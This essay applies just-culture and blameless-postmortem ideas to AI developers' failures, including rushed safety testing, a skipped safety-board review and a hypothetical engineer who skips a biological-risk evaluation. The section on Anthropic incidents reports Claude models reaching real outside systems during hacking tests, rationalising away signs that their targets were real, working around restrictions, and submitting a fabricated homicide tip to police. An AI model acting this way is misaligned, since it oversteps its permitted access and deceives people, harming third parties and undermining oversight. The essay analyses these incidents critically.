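A just culture is supposed to make an employer's decisions predictable, so two careful managers should reach the same verdict on the same facts. Cromie and Bott tested part of this in 2016 with staff of an aviation maintenance company. Cromie's slides, *Just Culture's shifting "line in the sand"*, describe one of the scenarios. George, a junior technician, uses an unapproved tool and damages a part, which costs the company $200,000. Participants choose a penalty on a scale from no discipline to dismissal. It then emerges that the company stocked only one of the correct tools, that another unit was using it, and that George would have had to wait an hour. He had often seen senior colleagues use the unapproved tool. The last thing his manager told him was that the task had better be done when the manager got back.

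Staff reasoned broadly as just culture recommends, but the level of discipline they started from varied among the company's six sites. North Americans were more punitive than Europeans, newer employees more than long-serving ones, and operational staff more than managers. The last result gives reason to doubt that a jury of peers would protect the worker, although it comes from a single company and the slides don't show how large the differences were.

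Lea and colleagues changed only what happened to the patient and found that outcomes shift judgments too. In both studies people gave their own opinions, so neither shows how much a flowchart would reduce disagreement. George's case suggests that it might not eliminate it. If he knew that the tool was unapproved, a manager using Reason's tree has to decide whether the procedure was workable. Two managers could follow the tree correctly and still
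 disagree: one could say yes, because George only had to wait an hour, and reach a "possible reckless violation", while the other could say no, because George's boss wanted the job finished, and reach a "system-induced violation".

A proper test would have several trained assessors judge the same cases separately, then compare their verdicts. Counting how often they agree is not enough, because they will often agree by chance when most acts are blameless. Statisticians correct for this with Cohen's kappa:

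κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

Suppose two assessors each find 90 percent of acts blameless. By chance they would agree on 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82 percent of cases. Kappa measures agreement beyond chance, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no better than chance. If the assessors agree on 85 percent of cases, kappa is 0.03 / 0.18, or about 0.17, and a worker would have little idea how they would judge her own act. There seems to be no published test of this kind for Reason's tree, Marx's algorithm or the NHS tools.

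Even consistent judgments of written cases would leave much of the problem untested, because in real cases somebody first has to collect the facts. Cromie gives the example of the 2013 train crash at Santiago de Compostela in Spain. The driver was traveling at twice the speed limit and had been on his phone, and within four days he faced 79 counts of homicide. The calls turned out to have come from a railway inspector. The last one ended just before the curve where the train crashed, and the line had no equipment there to slow the train automatically. Prosecutors charged the rail infrastructure company's safety director in 2017. Two assessors who would agree if given the same account could still disagree about the crash if one had heard only about the driver's speed and phone use, while the other had also heard about the inspector and the missing equipment.

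### Deliberate omissions by well-paid professionals

Nearly all of this evidence concerns pilots, controllers and hospital staff, and the reporting systems mainly protect people who made honest errors. Danish law gives no immunity for gross negligence, and the Dutch arrangement excludes intentional violations. The American rules, as Reason quotes them, cover only inadvertent violations. So the rise in reports doesn't show whether people would admit to deliberately skipping a safety check if their employer promised not to punish them.

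Such omissions are also easier to hide. When two aircraft come too close, the pilots know about it and the radar records it, so a controller who says nothing risks being found out. A missed check may leave no witness and no visible event. Protection from punishment could matter more for these omissions, because the employer has no other way to find out, or less, because the person can stay silent at almost no risk. Nobody has measured which effect is stronger.

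Pay and job prospects could also change the result. A professional who stands to earn a large bonus for finishing on time has a reason to skip a check, and immunity does not remove that reason. One who could easily find another job has less to fear from dismissal. The closest group that researchers have studied is doctors who don't clean their hands, since they are well paid and usually know the rule. But at the medical center that rewarded whole departments for good hand hygiene, observers only counted what staff did. The study therefore could not show whether doctors who hadn't cleaned their hands would admit it, or how an employer should treat those who did admit it.

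## How AI developers have assigned fault for their own failures

Software companies apply just culture through blameless review, in which a team investigates a failure without looking for someone to punish. AI developers have inherited this practice. John Allspaw wrote an influential early account, *Learning from Failure at Etsy*, in 2012 for the engineering blog of Etsy, an online marketplace, and later reposted it on his own site, Kitchen Soap.

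After an outage at Etsy, the engineers who contributed to it described what they did and when, what effects they saw, what they had expected and assumed, and how they understood events at the time. They could do this without fear of punishment. Allspaw drew on Dekker and, like Reason, argued that fear of a reprimand would keep the company from learning the details it needs to prevent the next failure. He answered the complaint that blameless review frees people from accountability by saying that engineers who make an error have to help fix its causes and teach their colleagues how to avoid it.

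Google's *Postmortem Culture* goes further, saying that a blameless review assumes everyone involved had good intentions and did the right thing with the information they had. It describes an engineer who released a change after thorough testing, accidentally took down a critical service, and reversed the change within four minutes. When he told the story at a company meeting, thousands of colleagues applauded, and he received two small bonuses from his peers. This is an easy case, because he had done the tests and owned up to the result. Neither Google nor Allspaw discusses an engineer who skipped the tests. Google's reliability engineers are confident that the practice has reduced outages, but they give no figures.

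### What "blameless" can hide

After an outage, reviewers can usually assume good intentions safely, because engineers seldom gain anything by breaking their own product. But skipping a safety evaluation may help someone launch on schedule. Reviewers who start by assuming that everyone did the right thing have no way to find out that someone knew the rule and broke it.

Allspaw's reasoning has the same gap. He argues that an engineer's action must have made sense to them at the time, or they would not have taken it. That is true of almost any deliberate act, including the hospital technologist's decision to forge a colleague's initials. Allspaw also quotes the safety researcher Erik Hollnagel, who says that just before an accident people may believe that it is impossible, that it has nothing to do with what they are doing, or that the result they want is well worth whatever risk there is.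 People can hold the last belief whether the risk they take is reckless or justified, so a reviewer who establishes only that they held it cannot tell which it was.

In TechBeacon's *Blameless postmortems don't work. Here's what does*, the consultant J. Paul Reed argues that people blame one another to relieve their own discomfort, and that calling a meeting "blameless" doesn't stop them. He would have teams admit the tendency and keep steering the discussion away from blame, which he calls being "blame-aware". At one company he worked with, reviews stayed hostile despite management's efforts to improve them. A senior vice president was holding separate weekly meetings where subordinates had to explain outages and "take responsibility", so they came to the reviews ready to blame each other. Reed offers little evidence beyond such stories, but this one shows that engineers judge a promise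 of no blame by how they are treated elsewhere in the company.

Some teams are so careful to avoid blame that they stop mentioning what anyone did. The Friday Deploy's *Is your "blameless" culture really blameless?* warns against this, because a team cannot look for the causes of a mistake it cannot talk about.

Some failures may also never prompt a blameless review. Google's usual triggers for one are visible downtime, lost data, an emergency intervention by the on-call engineer, a slow repair and a failure of monitoring. If a company released an AI model without running one of its safety evaluations, and the model ran smoothly, the omission might set off none of these triggers. Google also lets anyone with a stake in an event request a review, but that person would first have to know that the evaluation was missing.

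### The Claude Code leak

On March 31, 2026, a security researcher reported that the AI developer Anthropic had exposed the source code of its programming tool, Claude Code. *Anthropic mistakenly leaks its own AI coding tool's source code* (Nolan, 2026) describes a leak of around 500,000 lines in roughly 1,900 files. Anthropic had apparently uploaded the full original code to a public software registry instead of only the finished version that computers run. Anthropic blamed human error in packaging the release and said the leak included no sensitive customer data or credentials.

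Boris Cherny, who created Claude Code, responded in the spirit of blameless review. ITPro's *There was a manual deploy step that should have been better automated* quotes him as saying that "it's never an individual's fault - it's the process, the culture, or the infra[structure]". He said his team should have better automated a manual step in the release process. The team had already made some improvements, and more were coming. He named nobody, and ITPro mentions no disciplinary action.

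Cherny explained how the leak happened and what his team was doing about it, which many companies do not do, but he did not explain why the step was still manual. According to Nolan, an early version of Claude Code had exposed its source code in a similar way in February 2025. If the same weakness caused both leaks, Anthropic had more than a year to remove it. Blaming the process does not establish who was responsible for it or whether that person had asked for time to fix it.

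Accounts also differed on what the employee did. Roy Paz, a researcher at the security company LayerX, told Nolan that someone seemed to have taken a shortcut around the normal release safeguards. Anthropic said nobody had bypassed them. If Paz was right, the leak involved a violation, and the employer should find out why the employee took the shortcut. If Anthropic was right, one slip was enough to publish the code despite its ordinary safeguards, which supports Cherny's account. Paz also said that Anthropic seemed not to have strict checks in place, which would mean the employee had little to bypass.

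Cherny's "never" would apply whichever of them was right. It may reassure a frightened engineer and encourage colleagues to speak up, but it cannot be a finding about the leak, because it rules out individual fault before anyone has looked at the facts. Taken literally, it would also excuse an employee who leaked the code on purpose.

### The changes to Grok's instructions

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, blamed an employee when something similar happened to it. In February 2025, users of its chatbot, Grok, found a line in the system prompt, the standing instructions that a developer gives a model. It directed Grok to ignore sources that accused Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. Nolan (2025), in *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results*, reports the explanation from Igor Babuschkin, an xAI cofounder. An employee had made the change without asking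 anyone, thinking it would help. Babuschkin added that this person had come from OpenAI and hadn't "fully absorbed xAI's culture yet". He said that Musk had played no part, that xAI had removed the line as soon as people pointed it out, and that "the system is working as it should".

By Babuschkin's account, the employee meant well and saw nothing wrong with the change. Marx would probably call that at-risk behavior and have a manager coach the person in private. Babuschkin instead told the public where the employee used to work, which may have let colleagues guess who it was. He did not explain why a new employee could rewrite a public product's instructions alone. He had a point about openness, since outsiders caught the change only because xAI let users read the prompt, but by then it had already affected Grok's answers.

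Less than three months later, someone changed the prompt again. On May 14, 2025, Grok began answering unrelated questions with remarks about "white genocide" in South Africa. VentureBeat reproduces xAI's statement, in which the company blamed an "unauthorized modification" that directed Grok to give a particular response on a political topic. Someone had circumvented the company's review of prompt changes. xAI promised to publish its prompts, add checks so that employees couldn't change them without review, and have staff monitor Grok's answers around the clock. Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025) reports that xAI had also reversed the change.

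xAI did not say who made the change, why, or how they got around the review. "Unauthorized" establishes only that the person lacked permission. It could describe a saboteur, an employee who thought the review was a formality, or a manager who gave an order outside the proper process, and a just culture would treat these people very differently. Grok itself generated a reply blaming a "rogue employee", but a chatbot's output is no evidence of what happened inside the company.

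The May incident casts doubt on Babuschkin's claim that the system was working. He mentioned no review in February, so xAI may have introduced one between the two incidents, but if so, it soon failed. The company would have had a better chance of preventing the second change if it had treated the first mainly as a weakness in its controls. Its promises in May were almost entirely about controls, so its remedy was similar in kind to Anthropic's, although it had begun by blaming a person.

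Neither company published enough information for an outsider to judge the employees involved. To apply the substitution test, an outsider would have to know how other engineers at Anthropic handled the manual step and how often people at xAI edited the prompt without asking.

### GPT-4o's week of testing

Unlike the leak and the prompt changes, OpenAI's preparation to release GPT-4o in the spring of 2024 came close to a failure to test a model for danger. In a Washington Post investigation published that July and reprinted in the Sun Journal, three people familiar with the matter said that members of the safety team had felt pressure to speed through a new testing protocol to meet a May launch date set by OpenAI's leaders. The company sent invitations to a launch party before the tests began. One of the three said, "We basically failed at the process."

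A representative of OpenAI's preparedness team, which was responsible for the protocol, agreed that the tests had taken place in a single week and that the timing was "squeezed", but said the week had been enough to complete them. The team had carried out dry runs beforehand and arranged for human evaluators in several cities to be ready as soon as the model was, at a cost of hundreds of thousands of dollars. In April he and company leaders, including Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, had also agreed that if the tests turned up anything alarming, OpenAI would launch an earlier version of GPT-4o that the team had already tested. A spokesperson, Lindsey Held, said the company "didn't cut corners on our safety process" but recognized that the launch had been stressful. OpenAI promised to allow more time in future.

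Both sides agree that the testing was done in a week and under pressure, and neither alleges that anyone skipped a required test. They disagree about whether a week was long enough to do the tests properly, which is hard to judge without seeing the results.

The fallback plan is the best point in OpenAI's favor. It meant that bad results need not have delayed the launch, so testers had less reason to play them down. But the plan could work only if someone had time to recognize a bad result, and the team had warned the Safety Advisory Group, which advised leaders on the findings, that there would be limited time to analyze them. Many employees also expected the model to pass. People who are confident of a result, as the engineers who approved the shuttle's boosters were, may not look hard for a different one.

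If a tester did miss something that week, most of the responsibility would lie with the people who chose the date. The preparedness team's representative seemed to accept this when he said the team was rethinking how it did the tests, and that afterwards "we said, 'Let's not do it again.'"

The way the story came out is also evidence about OpenAI's culture. Employees had complained about the compressed schedule, but testing went ahead anyway. The three critics then spoke to a newspaper anonymously because they feared retaliation. In June 2024, current and former OpenAI employees had signed an open letter asking AI companies to let staff warn regulators and the public about risks despite confidentiality agreements. Whether or not OpenAI would have retaliated, a company whose staff fear retaliation lacks the trust that Reason put at the center of a just culture.

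Two departing researchers described a wider problem. Jan Leike, who resigned days after the launch, wrote that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products". William Saunders, who had left in February, had noticed a pattern of rushing safety work to meet a product's shipping date. Both disagreed with the company's direction, so they weren't neutral, but they had inside knowledge.

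### Testimony about OpenAI's safety board

In May 2026, witnesses in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, alleged that a model had reached users before the company's internal safety board reviewed it. Rosie Campbell, a former safety employee, testified that Microsoft had deployed a version of GPT-4 in India through Bing before the review, according to TechCrunch's *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope*. She did not think that model posed a huge risk, but she worried about the precedent, because OpenAI would need to follow its own process reliably when its models became more powerful.

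Murati testified that Altman told her OpenAI's legal department had decided that a new model did not need to go through the board, according to Peters (2026) in *Mira Murati tells the court that she couldn’t trust Sam Altman’s words*. Futurism's *Under Oath* reports that she answered "no" when a lawyer asked whether he had been telling the truth. She had contacted Jason Kwon, then general counsel, and made sure that the board reviewed the model anyway, according to TokenFeed's *the ceo of the ai safety company allegedly lied about ai safety*.

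Tasha McCauley, a former OpenAI board member, says in a news report carried by SarkariForms that Altman wrongly claimed the legal department had told him GPT-4 Turbo needed no review before its launch in India. Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, contended that Altman had released the model without a safety review and falsely told others that none was required, according to Piedmont Exedra.

It is unclear whether these people were describing one event or two. GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo are different models, and Campbell attributed the early deployment in India to Microsoft. The accounts of Murati's testimony don't identify the model she discussed. If it was GPT-4 Turbo, her account contradicts Molo's, unless the board reviewed the model only after it had reached some users. Molo's version is also a lawyer's contention, not testimony. The narrower allegation, that Altman misstated the legal department's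 position, is better supported because both Murati and McCauley gave evidence of it.

Neither woman was a neutral witness. McCauley had voted to fire Altman in 2023, and Murati has since cofounded an AI startup. But Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos,' distrust* (2026) reports that Murati also said she had wanted Altman to stay as chief executive, which makes it harder to dismiss her as an enemy. Altman testified, "I believe I am an honest and trustworthy businessperson," according to Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial*, but this general defense of his character doesn't answer the specific claim about the lawyers. The lawsuit was about whether OpenAI had betrayed its charitable mission, so jurors could reach a verdict without deciding what Altman had said about the review.

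If Murati is right, the episode shows why an investigator should start with the instructions people received. An engineer who released a model after the chief executive said the lawyers had waived its review would have made a mistake in Reason's sense, and most colleagues would have believed the chief executive too. Murati checked the claim, but she was a senior executive who could call the general counsel. A junior engineer might not have known whom to ask.

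David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School, told the jury that a nonprofit's board could not accept the conduct Molo described, even if the model turned out to be safe. Musk's side was paying him $1,500 an hour, and he assumed that Molo would prove the facts, but his principle doesn't depend on either. Like Campbell, he judged the decision to skip a review by what people knew beforehand, not by how it turned out.

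### Missed checks at Anthropic

In July 2026, after OpenAI announced that its models had broken out of an isolated test environment, Anthropic searched the records of 141,006 of its own evaluation runs. It found three incidents, the earliest from April, in which Claude had gained access to the real systems of outside organizations during tests of its hacking ability. The two organizations that Anthropic reached had not noticed the access. Anthropic had told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a "misunderstanding" with Irregular, the company that built the tests, had left the connection open.

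Anthropic said in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) that it was approaching the fixes as if it alone were responsible, "consistent with a blameless postmortem culture". That was more generous than blaming a contractor. Anthropic also listed checks that could have prevented the incidents or revealed them sooner, such as testing every route to the internet beforehand, watching the logs in real time and reading the transcripts more thoroughly. It did not say why nobody had done them. Staff on each side may have assumed that the other side was checking, which would be a mistake. Or someone may have decided that the checks would take too long, which would be a choice that the word "misunderstanding" does not cover.

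In July, Anthropic considered the incidents closer to an operational failure than to a fault in the model. After learning more, it blamed both in *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, published on August 31, 2026. It said the models had used motivated reasoning to explain away signs that their targets were real, and had been willing to do harm to complete a narrow task. The company also admitted that it had relied largely on a single layer of defense. That spring it had moved about 150 product engineers to work on security, reliability and privacy, but this work had missed evaluations, especially those run by outside partners.

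On September 9, Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) disclosed a fourth incident, from January, that the company's first search had missed. Staff found it in August while gathering transcripts for an independent investigation by METR. Anthropic employees would be free to speak to METR's investigators, and not only to their own managers. The revisions also show how little a company may know when it first explains a failure. Cherny and Babuschkin both assigned fault before any independent investigation.

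The August account includes another failure that more closely resembles a skipped evaluation. Anthropic trains its models partly on practice tasks, and a badly designed task can teach a model to cheat. Automated monitors flag suspicious tasks, and people decide whether each warning is valid. By the spring of 2026, the company was producing tasks faster than it could vet them. In April it stopped all changes to them for about a month, rebuilt the review process and flagged problems in more than 10 percent of the tasks. It also found that human reviewers had sometimes dismissed valid warnings, so flawed tasks stayed in training longer than they should have.

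A reviewer who wrongly dismisses a warning has probably made a mistake, and most colleagues facing so many warnings would make some too. Anthropic responded by tightening the criteria for dismissing a warning, which is a sensible remedy for mistakes. It did not say whether any reviewer had kept up with the workload by dismissing warnings without looking at them. The monthlong stop is more encouraging because it gave the people doing the checks time to catch up.

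### The false tip to the Philadelphia police

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published on October 9, described a further set of failures. In the most widely reported case, staff had asked a small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, to invent and carry out tasks on randomly chosen web pages. One page was about an unsolved homicide and had a form for tips to the Philadelphia police. The model submitted a message claiming to remember someone near the scene who matched the description, although the page contained no description. The police website marked the tip as spam and never forwarded it to investigators, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026).

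The model sent the tip on July 18. Anthropic found it in its test logs on September 28, according to Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026). The company told the police on October 7, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police say website received "false homicide tip" from Anthropic AI* (2026). The police called the delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable".

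That delay has two parts, and they raise different questions of fault. For ten weeks, apparently nobody at Anthropic knew about the tip. The company had admitted in August that it generally reviewed only a sample of evaluation transcripts, and only after the evaluations had run, so the cause was probably its monitoring arrangements and not one inattentive employee. For the next nine days, people at Anthropic did know. They may have needed the time to confirm the facts or look for similar cases, but in July the company had taken no more than three days after identifying the incidents to notify Irregular and the organizations it could reach. Someone decided when to tell the police, and Anthropic could explain that decision without naming the person.

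Anthropic attributed most of the behavior in its October report to "persistence", in which Claude works around a restriction instead of stopping. That explanation doesn't fit well with the false homicide tip Claude sent to Philadelphia police. Staff had told the model not to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive, but their instructions "did not rule out form submissions", as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026). Inventing a witness's memory was still a fault in the model, whatever its instructions were. But people wrote those instructions and chose to let the model act on random live websites. An account that concentrates on the model can obscure those choices, much as xAI's first explanation blamed an employee and obscured the lack of controls.

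The company's remedies covered both. It was changing how it trains its models, and it turned off live internet access for all internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring would reliably catch such behavior. It also described the real-world impact of the cases as minimal. The tip had little impact only because a spam filter caught it. If the filter had missed it, the same model with the same instructions could have led detectives to spend time looking for a suspect who didn't exist.

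## Judging staff who skip a safety evaluation under launch pressure

Public accounts of AI developers' failures rarely reveal what the people involved knew or what their managers had told them, and the verdict usually depends on both. An invented case can supply those facts. Suppose a company's safety framework requires a biological-risk evaluation of the final version of every model before release, to find out whether the model could help someone make a biological weapon. The evaluation consists of twenty test runs. It takes five days on the safety team's usual computers, or three with extra ones. The final version of a new model is ready on Monday morning, and a director has set the launch for Thursday morning. One engineer is responsible for the evaluation. The model goes out on Thursday without a complete one, for one of six reasons:

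1. She spreads the runs across the extra computers and forgets to start one of them.
2. She tests a version from the week before, because she thinks the changes since then are trivial.
3. The product team has taken over the safety team's computers, and the director never answers her request for others. She skips the evaluation and says nothing when the launch goes ahead.
4. She has enough computers, but her team skipped this evaluation before each of its last five launches, so she skips it too.
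5. She skips the evaluation and records it as done.
6. The director tells her, falsely, that the company's safety committee has waived the evaluation.

In every version of the case, the employee who skipped the evaluation is sober, properly trained, has a clean record and means no harm. Nobody has noticed any harm from the model, so the company has to set aside the assumption in Reason's decision tree that an accident or near miss has occurred.

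| What the engineer did | Reason's tree | Substitution test | Marx's model | Restorative process |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forgot a run | Blameless error | Passes if colleagues admit they might forget too | Human error: console her | She reports the gap and helps prevent another |
| Tested an older version | Blameless or possibly negligent error, but a possible reckless violation if she knew the rule excluded it | Depends on whether colleagues would have thought the changes trivial | At-risk behavior: coach her | She explains her reasoning, and the model's developers explain what had changed |
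| Had no computers | System-induced violation | Passes for skipping the test, but may fail for staying silent | No fault for skipping the test; her silence may be at-risk or reckless | The director answers for the missing computers, and she answers for her silence |
| Followed the team's habit | Possible reckless violation | Passes | At-risk behavior: coach her | The whole team and its managers account for the habit |
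| Recorded the test as done | Possible reckless violation | Fails | Reckless if she knew the danger | She corrects the record and answers to those who relied on it |
| Believed the false waiver | Blameless error | Passes | At most human error | The director owes her and her colleagues the truth |

### Errors, false records and false permission

The engineer who forgot a run is the easiest to judge. She didn't mean to leave it out, she wasn't breaking a procedure at the time, and few colleagues could be sure of starting all twenty runs in a hurry. The shortened schedule also made the lapse more likely, because she had to divide the work among machines she didn't normally use.

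For the engineer who tested an older version, the outcome under Reason's tree depends on what she believed about the rule. If she thought "final version" left room for small changes, she made a mistake, and her peers would judge whether it was a reasonable one. If she knew it didn't, she knowingly broke a workable procedure. Marx would look at what she believed about the danger. She saw none in either case, so he would recommend coaching. That is more useful here because it would address her actual misjudgment. Even a short round of further training can change what a model will help people do, and one purpose of testing the final version is to catch changes its developers didn't expect.

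The engineer who believed the false claim of a waiver relied on someone with apparent authority, as most of her colleagues would have. (Mira Murati testified that OpenAI's chief executive made a similar claim.) Her excuse would be weaker if the company had told everyone that only the committee could announce a waiver, but the director would still be more to blame than she is.

Recording a skipped test as done is worse than only skipping it, but Reason's tree doesn't separate the two. Investigators would take the omission and the false entry through the tree separately, and both would come out as a "possible reckless violation", the same verdict as for the engineer who openly followed her team's habit. The substitution test does separate them, since colleagues who skip a test might still refuse to lie about it. Marx would need to know whether the engineer who made the false entry saw the danger.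 She probably did, like the technologist who forged a colleague's initials. But if she sincerely thought the evaluation was a formality, skipping it would be at-risk behavior, and her manager would need some other reason to punish the lie.

One good reason to discipline an employee for recording a skipped safety evaluation as completed is that everyone who approved the launch relied on that record. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which oversees American nuclear plants, prohibits people from deliberately submitting information they know to be incomplete or inaccurate in a way that matters to the regulator, whether or not they understood the danger. An AI developer could adopt the same principle and would not have to prove recklessness before disciplining someone for a false test record.

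An employer can still be investigated when an employee falsifies a record. At the San Onofre nuclear plant in California, a fire lookout lied repeatedly over five years about making his hourly rounds, according to Courthouse News. His was one of four cases of willful misconduct there that led the NRC to order the plant's owner to investigate its safety culture and make changes.

### The engineer without computers

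Nobody can run the evaluation without computers, so every approach excuses this engineer for not running it. It is harder to judge what she should have done about the launch.

Investigators using Reason's tree have to decide whether the procedure was workable. If the procedure was "Complete the evaluation by Thursday", it was not workable, and the engineer's violation was system-induced. If it was "Don't release the model until the evaluation is complete", it was workable, because the company could have waited, and the verdict is a "possible reckless violation". The second reading is correct, because the framework requires the evaluation before release without setting a date for it. However, the director decided to release the model, and the engineer could only object.

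In *Meeting Expectations*, Hudson, Vuijk and colleagues (2008) used research in the oil and gas industry to propose a replacement for Reason's tree. They call it "situational non-compliance" when people lack the time or resources to both do the job and follow the rules. Their usual remedy is to fix the procedure or the shortage instead of the worker. They also hold workers responsible for reporting procedures they can't follow and, where appropriate, refusing to work under them. By that standard, the engineer was right to ask for computers but should also have told someone on Thursday that the test was missing.

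Her culpability for staying silent depends on what she thought the director knew. She may have taken his failure to reply as a decision to launch without the test, and so had little reason to think a reminder would change anything. But if she realized he believed the test was complete, she knowingly let him release an untested model, which Marx would call reckless if she understood the danger. The substitution test is less helpful here. Her colleagues might well have kept quiet too, but possibly because they were all afraid of the director.

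If she had sent him one sentence saying that nobody had done the evaluation, there would be almost nothing left to hold against her.

### The habit the whole team shares

The approaches disagree most about the engineer who followed her team's habit. Because she knowingly broke a workable procedure, investigators using Reason's tree would place her in the grey area as a possible reckless violator without comparing her with her colleagues, a test she would easily pass. Marx would coach her if she saw no serious danger in what everyone was doing. A restorative process would also involve the rest of the team and the managers who let the habit form.

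Reason's chapter *Engineering a Safety Culture* offers a way to narrow the gap. It cites the psychologist Willem Albert Wagenaar, who observed that once a dangerous practice becomes habitual, people run the risk without thinking instead of taking it deliberately. An engineer who never thinks about the evaluation hardly skips it "knowingly", so the tree would lead to "blameless error". But a five-day test is difficult to leave out without thinking. That could happen if someone had removed it from the team's launch plan long ago and the engineer had never seen it there, but the engineer in this case knows about the evaluation and decides against it.

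Marx's verdict fits her better, and Hudson and colleagues give a reason. They argue that a charge of recklessness is hard to support against people who have worked the same way for years without an accident, because they may have genuinely concluded that the risk was acceptable. Her conclusion would be sincere but poorly founded. If each untested launch had a one-in-ten chance of releasing a dangerous model, the team would still have a 59 percent chance (0.9⁵) of getting through five launches without releasing one. Even that calculation assumes that somebody would have noticed a dangerous model.

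Coaching only the engineer who skipped the evaluation would achieve little, since the next engineer would skip it too. Wagenaar thought that training people to appreciate risks was of little use once the wrong actions had become habitual, and Reason concluded that supervisors on the spot were the main people who could change those habits. If the supervisors share the habit, someone above them has to end it. The company should also find out who first dropped the evaluation. That person had no habit to follow and could not point to earlier launches that had skipped it without harm, so they may have seen the risk more clearly than anyone who came later.

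The verdict changes if she privately thought the team was wrong. She would then have consciously disregarded a risk she considered serious. Her colleagues' behavior would explain her choice, but the choice would not be at-risk behavior in Marx's sense. Managers have to establish what she believed, and they may be too quick to assume the worst. Hudson and colleagues report that people using their model without training correctly identified fewer than half of the behaviors they judged, often mistaking other kinds of rule-breaking for recklessness. About 20 minutes of training raised the figure to more than 85 percent. Answers were correct if they matched the model's own categories, so the result shows that managers can learn to apply a scheme, but not that the scheme is fair.

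### Judging the director

The director decided earlier than the engineer and had more options, so the company should judge him for his own acts, not merely as part of her circumstances. A Thursday launch was possible with the extra computers, but the last runs would have finished just as the model went out. That left no time to study the results or act on a bad one, so he had effectively assumed that the model would pass.

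He is most responsible for ignoring the request for computers. If he overlooked her message in a crowded inbox, he made an error, though someone in his position should have checked. If he understood that the evaluation could not take place and launched anyway, he consciously disregarded the risk. Unlike the engineer, he can't claim that the procedure was unworkable, because he could have moved the date.

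When a team habitually breaks a rule, Hudson and colleagues argue, either its managers knew and ignored it, perhaps to meet production targets, or they did not know, which raises doubts about how they were managing. A director who had approved five launches without asking for the evaluation would be open to criticism in either case. Vietnam Airlines has a table of consequences, based on Hudson's work, that calls for a review of management's role even when an employee faces criminal charges.

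The director deserves the least blame if the engineer recorded the skipped test as done, because she deceived him. The company should still ask whether she had reason to think he would punish her for telling the truth.

The first question about the false waiver is whether the director knew it was false, since he may have misunderstood a committee member. If he made it up, his lie is at least as serious as the false test record, and he used his authority to make an honest colleague carry it out. Passing the substitution test is a poor defense for someone who knew what he was doing, even though another director under the same pressure might have told the same lie.

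Similarly, *A Practical Guide for Enhancing Safety Culture* (2026), from Britain's nuclear regulator, ONR, holds leaders accountable for their decisions when flawed procedures or unrealistic targets they designed lead to an error on the front line. Organizations seem to find this difficult. In a survey of 3,480 workers at 15 British nuclear organizations, accountability scored lowest of the six aspects of safety culture measured.

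The director may also have had little choice about the date, for example if the chief executive had already announced it to the press. Investigators should then continue upward until they reach someone who could have moved the launch without asking permission. That person can't use the date as an excuse. A competitor being about to release a similar model doesn't excuse them either, because they could still have delayed the launch, even if waiting would have cost the company money.

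### When pressure excuses

In-house aircraft certifiers are in much the same position as the engineer, because they work for the company whose product they may have to hold back. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA, 2025) found that a Boeing employee had pressured one of the company's certifiers to sign off on a 737 MAX to meet the delivery schedule, even though the certifier had determined that the aircraft did not comply with the applicable standards. The FAA listed this interference among the violations for which it proposed fines of about $3.1 million.

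American law forbids supervisors at makers of large passenger aircraft from interfering with these certifiers. According to the text published by FindLaw, interference includes harassment, berating and threats that a reasonable person would see as attempts to exert improper influence, as well as giving certifiers other duties that conflict with their certification work. A supervisor can therefore break the law by overloading a certifier, even without making threats. The provision deals with the supervisor's conduct and doesn't settle whether a certifier who gives in has an excuse.

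A threat to the engineer's job can be a partial excuse. If the director tells her to skip the test or lose her job, much of the blame moves to him. How much remains with her depends on what she stood to lose, how serious a danger she knew about, and whether she could have gone to someone else. An engineer whose visa depends on her employer has more to fear than one who could find similar work within a week. The threat explains why she skipped the test better than it explains months of silence afterwards, especially if she has since left the company.

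An impossible workload fully excuses people for not doing what they couldn't do, but not for claiming they did it. Workload also contributes to honest errors. The European Union Agency for Railways (2022) expects organizations to recognize that time pressure, workload and fatigue affect how safely people behave. If the engineer had time for only the evaluation or a product demonstration and chose the demonstration, the company needs to find out who told her which mattered more.

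A wish to please is the weakest excuse, although it may be the most common. Hudson and colleagues cite a study of British railway shunters, the workers who move and couple wagons, in which most violations were attempts to get the job done, not to benefit themselves. The Australian Constructors Association's *Applying Fair Just Culture Principles in Decision Making* (2019) also separates violations meant to help the organization from those meant to help the individual. This distinction is harder to apply to AI developers, because an engineer who owns shares in the company can help both the company and herself by launching on time. Even if she only wanted to please the director, nobody forced her to skip the evaluation. But the director shares the responsibility if he praised every fast launch and never asked about the tests.

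To tell these kinds of pressure apart, an investigator can ask what would have happened if the engineer had refused to go along with the launch. If the director had threatened her, she would have risked her job. If she had no computers to run the test on, the test still would not have been run, though the director might have postponed the launch. If she only wanted to please him, he might have thanked her for telling him. Evidence of how he treated earlier objections would help, because she may have had good reason to expect retaliation even if he never threatened her.

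Research on North Sea oil workers suggests that much of this pressure is predictable. Four factors explained 64 percent of the variation in self-reported rule-breaking: an expectation that they would have to bend the rules, confidence in their own ability, opportunities for shortcuts, and poor planning. Workers seldom said they intended to break rules, but many expected to. The data were self-reported, and oil platforms are very different from AI laboratories. Still, allowing three days for a five-day test is poor planning in any industry, and staff who see that schedule may expect from the start to break the rule.

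### Harm that nobody sees

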